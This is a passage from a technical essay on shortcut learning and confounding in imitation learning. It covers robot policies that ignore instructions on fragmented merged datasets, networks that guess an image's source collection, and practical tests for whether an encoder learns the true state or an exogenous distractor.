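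Wen and colleagues' remedy adds a second network, which is trained to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal code. The imitator is trained to remove information about the previous action from that code, except for information the previous action shares with the next one. In Hopper, the full method raised the reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. A version using only the second network predicted held-out expert actions with more than ten times the error of ordinary imitation, yet still reached a reward of 683. Wen and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations.

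The closest evidence that more demonstrations can do harm comes from Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They recorded 100 hours of an expert program driving in a simulator. Beyond a certain amount of data, returns diminished and performance in unfamiliar surroundings got worse. They explain that most driving is uneventful, so extra hours add many more ordinary moments and too few new situations. One result was a car that stopped too often and had trouble starting again, because a stationary car in the recordings nearly always stays stationary a moment longer.

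This has a similar effect to the paired method's decline, but a different cause. The paired method loses good candidates from a fixed list, whereas the driving program learns its features gradually, and its expert's rare reactions have little influence because common ones outnumber them. Codevilla and colleagues also found that results varied considerably with the network's random starting values and the order of the training examples, so comparing dataset sizes requires several runs at each size.

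### Robots trained on merged datasets

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often train them on merged recordings from many laboratories. The best-known collection, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million episodes.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead tried to pick up a can of coke, a task that occurs only in a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues attribute this to fragmentation. Each laboratory has its own rooms, camera angles and tasks, so a policy can identify the laboratory from the image and guess the task without using the instruction.

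They model the problem with two datasets that have no tasks or camera angles in common. Within each dataset, the task and angle are independent. In the merged data, their normalised mutual information is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropy, or variety measured in bits, of the tasks and the angles in both datasets. With one task and one angle in each dataset, C is zero and the result is 1, so the angle reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the result falls to 1/3.

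The formula overstates how much variety helps. The ordinary mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the camera angle still reveals with certainty which dataset an image comes from. With more variety, that bit is a smaller share of the information needed to identify the task, since it leaves four possible tasks instead of one. The datasets need to overlap to reduce the mutual information itself.

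Experiments by Xing and colleagues support both remedies. In simulation, policies began to succeed on new combinations of angle and object position when each dataset covered a wider range of angles or when the datasets' ranges moved closer together. But going from two angles to ten while giving each task its own angle reduced one model's success to zero, because every angle then identified a task.

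Researchers trained an existing model, π0, on a real robot arm, with one object filmed from one angle and another object from a second angle. They then swapped the angles.

| Training data | Degree of shortcut use | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each with its own angle | 0.60 | 20% |
| With artificial views from the other angle | 0.15 | 55% |
| With a third object filmed from both angles | 0 | 75% |

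The third object connects the two datasets because its instruction stays the same while the angle changes. These tests varied the kind of data, not only the amount. Adding the object also added recordings, but the artificial views helped without new recordings. Xing and colleagues warn that more data with the same fragmentation could make policies worse. Their evidence for this is indirect. For example, some successful robot models used only a carefully filtered part of the collection.

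*APT* (2026) explains why ignoring the instruction raises training loss so little. If an image leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, a model that sees only the image can have a training loss at most ε above that of a model that sees both. If one instruction accompanies a scene 99% of the time and another accompanies it 1% of the time, ε is about 0.08 bits. This is a near-tie like the one between the state and the distractor, but the instruction's advantage does not shrink with more data of the same kind, whereas the true pair's advantage shrinks with each further step. According to *APT*, training tends towards the image-only solution because it is simpler.

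Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the problem. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the model could usually identify the task from the image alone.

### When guessing the source teaches something useful

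The strongest contrary evidence comes from photographs. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to predict which of several large image collections a picture came from. This is like predicting the agent, with datasets in place of agents. With three collections and a million training images from each, the accuracy on new images was 84.7%, where chance is 33.3%. Twenty machine learning researchers who tried the same task scored 45.4%.

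With the same training method, accuracy at guessing which collection an image came from rose from 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. As a control, Liu and He divided one collection into three at random. Networks trained to tell the three parts apart could only memorise the training images, and their accuracy on new images stayed at chance.

They then froze the network's features and trained a simple classifier on top of them to recognise 1,000 kinds of object.

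| Features | Accuracy at recognising objects |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | 6.7% |
| Guessing among three collections | 27.7% |
| Guessing among four | 34.2% |
| Guessing among five | 34.2% |
| Guessing among six | 34.8% |
| MoCo v3, a contrastive method | 76.7% |

The network therefore learned something about objects by guessing the source, though far less than with a method designed for that purpose. Adding a fourth collection improved the results, which fits the idea that more varied sources help, but adding a fifth did not.

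It is less clear what the network used to guess the source. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours, and accuracy stayed well above chance, so they concluded that superficial traces were not the main explanation. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) examines which differences remain, using transformations that isolate one type of information at a time.

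In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found a trace that the corruptions had not removed. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves marks that depend on the original size. The researchers gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels wide, a size common in one of the collections. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to that collection. The researchers also trained networks only on the differences between original images and resized copies. These networks reached 88% to 89% accuracy, better than networks trained on the images themselves.

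Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest that more training data helps because it shows the network each collection's range of sizes more accurately. By their own figures, 2,000 images already represent one collection's range almost perfectly, so this can't easily explain an improvement that continued from 100,000 to a million images. The network may need the extra images to learn how to detect the marks.

They also grouped images by DINOv2 features, without using the collection labels. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, which they take as a sign that the collections' contents hardly differ. But a linear classifier trained with the labels on the same features reached 66.9%. Grouping finds the largest differences between images, such as dogs versus beaches, and can miss smaller ones that still separate the collections. The marks from resizing matter a great deal, but they are unlikely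 to explain the useful object features, because an image's original size reveals little about whether it shows a dog or a boat.

The photographs differ from the test environment of Levine and colleagues in several ways that favour useful features. The collections have lasting differences in content, such as more product pictures in one and more scenery in another, so a single image remains informative. Almost all such differences between agents A and B disappear within a few steps. A network can also hold many features at once, and a later classifier can use labels to select the useful ones. The encoder in the test environment has only a single bit, so it cannot represent the state if it encodes the distractor.

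The photographs are worse in one respect, because the collection they come from affects how they were resized and compressed as well as what they show. Resizing and compression leave marks on an image, like the scratch on a robot's lens. An Ex-BMDP excludes such marks, but real recordings from two robots probably contain some.

### Tests for an encoder trained on agent prediction

Accuracy on held-out recordings can't rule out that the model relies on the distractor, so the owner of the two robots needs other tests, though each misses some cases. The distractor figures below are calculated from the test environment's parameters.

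A researcher could start by training the encoder several times and comparing the results on the same images. Two encoders that have both learned the state agree on every image once their codes are matched up, whereas an encoder that has learned the state and one that has learned the distractor agree on only half. Late in an episode, with 5,000 trajectories per agent, the paired method learns the distractor in about half of all runs, so five runs on separate recordings would all learn it only about 3% of the time.

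The recordings have to be separate because the paired method checks every pair of bits and would return the same answer each time from the same data. If she splits one dataset into five, the method may also pick close copies of the state by luck, but they still agree with the state on more than 90% of images on average. A neural network can give different results on the same data if the random seed changes. Changing the pretrained network is also worthwhile, since *When Listening Becomes Easier* found that networks trained on the same robot data differed greatly in how readily they learned a shortcut.

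Repeated training reveals disagreement between encoders but not which encoder is right. It also misses mistakes that every run makes. For example, the inverse model that merges opposite rooms in a ring would do so each time, and the encoder from every run would probably detect a scratch on one robot's lens.

A second test uses the common starting state. If all episodes start at the charging dock, the encoder should give every first image the same code, regardless of the lighting or who is walking past. The distractor's first value varies between episodes, so comparing the codes from ten episodes would almost certainly expose an encoder that tracks it. This requires one encoder that works at every step, which is natural for a camera. In the test environment, however, the bits change places at each step, so an encoder for step 20 can't be applied to the first observation.

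An encoder that gives every image the same code also passes this test, as does one that merges the dock with another room. The test also misses any exogenous factor that is the same at every start, for instance if all runs begin at eight in the morning with the blinds up. If the robots do not always start in exactly the same place, a good encoder may fail.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses control over the starting state to find features that an imitator should ignore. It proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never removes a feature that influences the expert, and that choosing the starting state lets the method remove more of the other features. The experiments used two simple control tasks with features that were already separate, whereas an encoder for camera images has to find its features first.

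A third approach is to change the exogenous content while keeping the state fixed. The owner could park the robot, open the blinds and ask people to walk past, then check that the code stays the same. She has to repeat this at the same spot in several separate runs, because the distractor's random bit never changes within an episode, and a code that tracks only that bit would pass a test done in one episode. She should also move the robot while the surroundings stay the same, to check that the code changes when the state does.

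Tests on robot policies use the same principle in reverse. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction, which should change the robot's action. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) shows why one such change may not be enough. After the objects moved, five models reached almost exclusively for the place where the requested object had been during training. The scene's usual task also happened there, so either the scene or the instruction could have caused the error. When a further test paired a familiar scene with a different instruction, none of the models used the object's actual location. Three still went to the scene's usual place, while the π family of models went to the place associated with the new instruction.

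These tests cover only the changes someone thinks to make. Liu and He tried four kinds of image corruption and still did not detect the traces left by resizing. Edited images also have the same weakness as the swap test on robot video, which is that the encoder never saw such changes in training.

The owner could also bring in a robot with a different policy, such as agent C, which prefers state 0. She would keep the encoder fixed and check how well its codes for pairs of images distinguish the new robot from an old one. With 500 test episodes each from A and C, the true state predicts the agent more accurately than the distractor does, by about six standard errors. She would not know in advance what accuracy the true state allows, but she could estimate it by training a new predictor on A and C, then compare that predictor's accuracy with what the old codes allow.

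The new agent's chance of changing state must depend on which state it is in. If it were 10% in every state, accuracy late in an episode would be 70% with either the state or the distractor. The new agent should also use the same camera and work in the same places at the same times of day. Otherwise it will introduce new clues to its identity, like the ten camera angles in the experiment by Xing and colleagues.

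The most direct test is to measure encoder accuracy as the dataset grows, using a small set of images for which the owner has noted the robot's position. These images need to come from many different drives. If she labels 100 images from a single drive, an encoder that tracks only the distractor scores 100%, because it is either right or wrong for the whole drive, and renaming the codes corrects it if it is wrong. With 20 images from 20 drives, the same encoder would match the true positions only about half the time, allowing for chance variation.

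A gradual decline is harder to detect than a completely wrong encoder. Detecting a fall from 87% to 82% takes roughly 400 labelled images, plus several training runs at each dataset size, and the sizes must be close enough together to show the shape of the curve. The paired method's calculated score rises before it falls, so it passes 82% twice. An owner who compared those two points would conclude that more data made no difference.
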